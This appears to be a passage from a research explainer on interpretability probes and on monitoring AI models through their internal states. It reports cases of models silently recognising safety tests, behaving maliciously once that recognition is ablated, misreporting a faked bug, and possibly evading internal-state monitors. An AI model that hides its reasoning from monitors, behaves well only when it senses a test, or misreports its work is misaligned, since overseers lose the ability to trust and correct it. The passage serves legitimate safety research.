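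Splits and control tasks mainly guard against false successes, but they also affect what a failure means. A probe that fails when the same landmarks appear in training and testing has failed an easy test, since memorising names would have helped. A probe that fails only on new landmarks may have had too few examples to find a general rule. If a probe learns random labels but not the real ones, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failure. Any planted variable should be tested on the same split as the real one, or the comparison will make the probe look more capable than it is.

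One lens may miss an intermediate step that a better lens would find. In a preliminary result, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It does this partly by discarding groups of hidden states whose derivatives are noisy enough to spoil the average. When the J-lens finds no trace of an intermediate step, noise in that average could therefore be the reason.

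Whether a lens finds a property can also depend on what the model is asked. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When they asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable one, "unacceptable", but the J-lens never showed "adjective". When they asked what part of speech would come next, the J-lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions in the same passage. They conclude that the model represented the property and used it both times, which goes a little too far, because a model can choose a word that fits without classifying it as an adjective. Still, a researcher who had tried only the first question might have wrongly concluded that the model could not represent the property for that passage.

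The most informative check to add first is usually a causal intervention that copies the whole hidden state from one prompt to another, because it requires no guess about how the model encodes the variable. If the intervention changes the answer as predicted, a better probe at that place may be worth training. If it changes nothing, the researcher may have the wrong position, or the model may also store the variable elsewhere, and training a better probe would probably be a waste of time.

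Generalisation tests take more work because researchers have to control what the model learns. In small models, they are worth running even when a probe succeeds, since Ye and colleagues found that a memorising model can also contain a readable bridge entity. For commercial models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, tests that use newly invented facts are a partial substitute.

### Using internal states to monitor a model

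The same uncertainty affects efforts to monitor deployed models. Developers often have a second model read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop the agent before it does harm. This works less well if the agent does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

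The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. A monitor that reads hidden states could in principle catch reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

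*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state into a text description, and the second has to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

Researchers at Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but did not say so. In one scenario, the model declined on ethical grounds to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions of the model's hidden states included the idea that the scenario was constructed, but its written reasoning did not. The method's measure of test recognition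 exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, although the model hardly ever mentioned a test in most of them.

A description that sounds right may still contain errors because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, training doesn't directly reward accuracy. A sentence's words can help the second copy rebuild the state even if the sentence is false. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also used a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. This is stronger evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

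In a similar case, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a Claude model faced a safety test. When they removed the directions for these words, the model could behave maliciously where it had previously behaved well. Its recognition of the test was therefore affecting its behaviour, so its good behaviour in the test was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Detecting the recognition with a probe would not have been enough to show this effect.

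They also tested whether concepts that appeared in the lens after training caused better behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, they asked the model for a progress report after an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test of deception, removing similar directions undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse, so the effect was less specific.

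These results justify using readouts to look for problems, but a clean reading doesn't prove that there are none. Gurnee and colleagues say they would not rely on the J-space alone, because a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through that space. A plan might also involve a concept with no single-token name, or a model might learn to evade a monitor that reads its internal states.

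The formula for a failed probe also applies to a monitor that raises no flag, and the result depends on d, the share of harmful cases the monitor would detect. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 would be real. Human reviewers, or a slower method that uses more compute, could still check the roughly 10,000 flagged runs far more easily than all million. But if the monitor missed 81% of harmful runs, as Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed 81% of one kind of error, 81 of the 100 would pass without a flag.

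Nobody has a large collection of real cases of hidden harmful reasoning to measure d from, so researchers train models to misbehave in known ways and check whether a readout reveals it. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. Behaviour that was deliberately trained in may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself, so such tests could overestimate how well a monitor works.

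Lindsey judges that tools of this kind already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their effectiveness and limits well. For now, a sensible monitor would combine internal readouts with written reasoning, actions and ordinary security checks. Its developers should also report how often it misses each kind of failure, because an overall score can hide these misses. Subhnil and colleagues' probe had an overall AUROC of 0.81 but missed four out of five solutions ruined by a single step.
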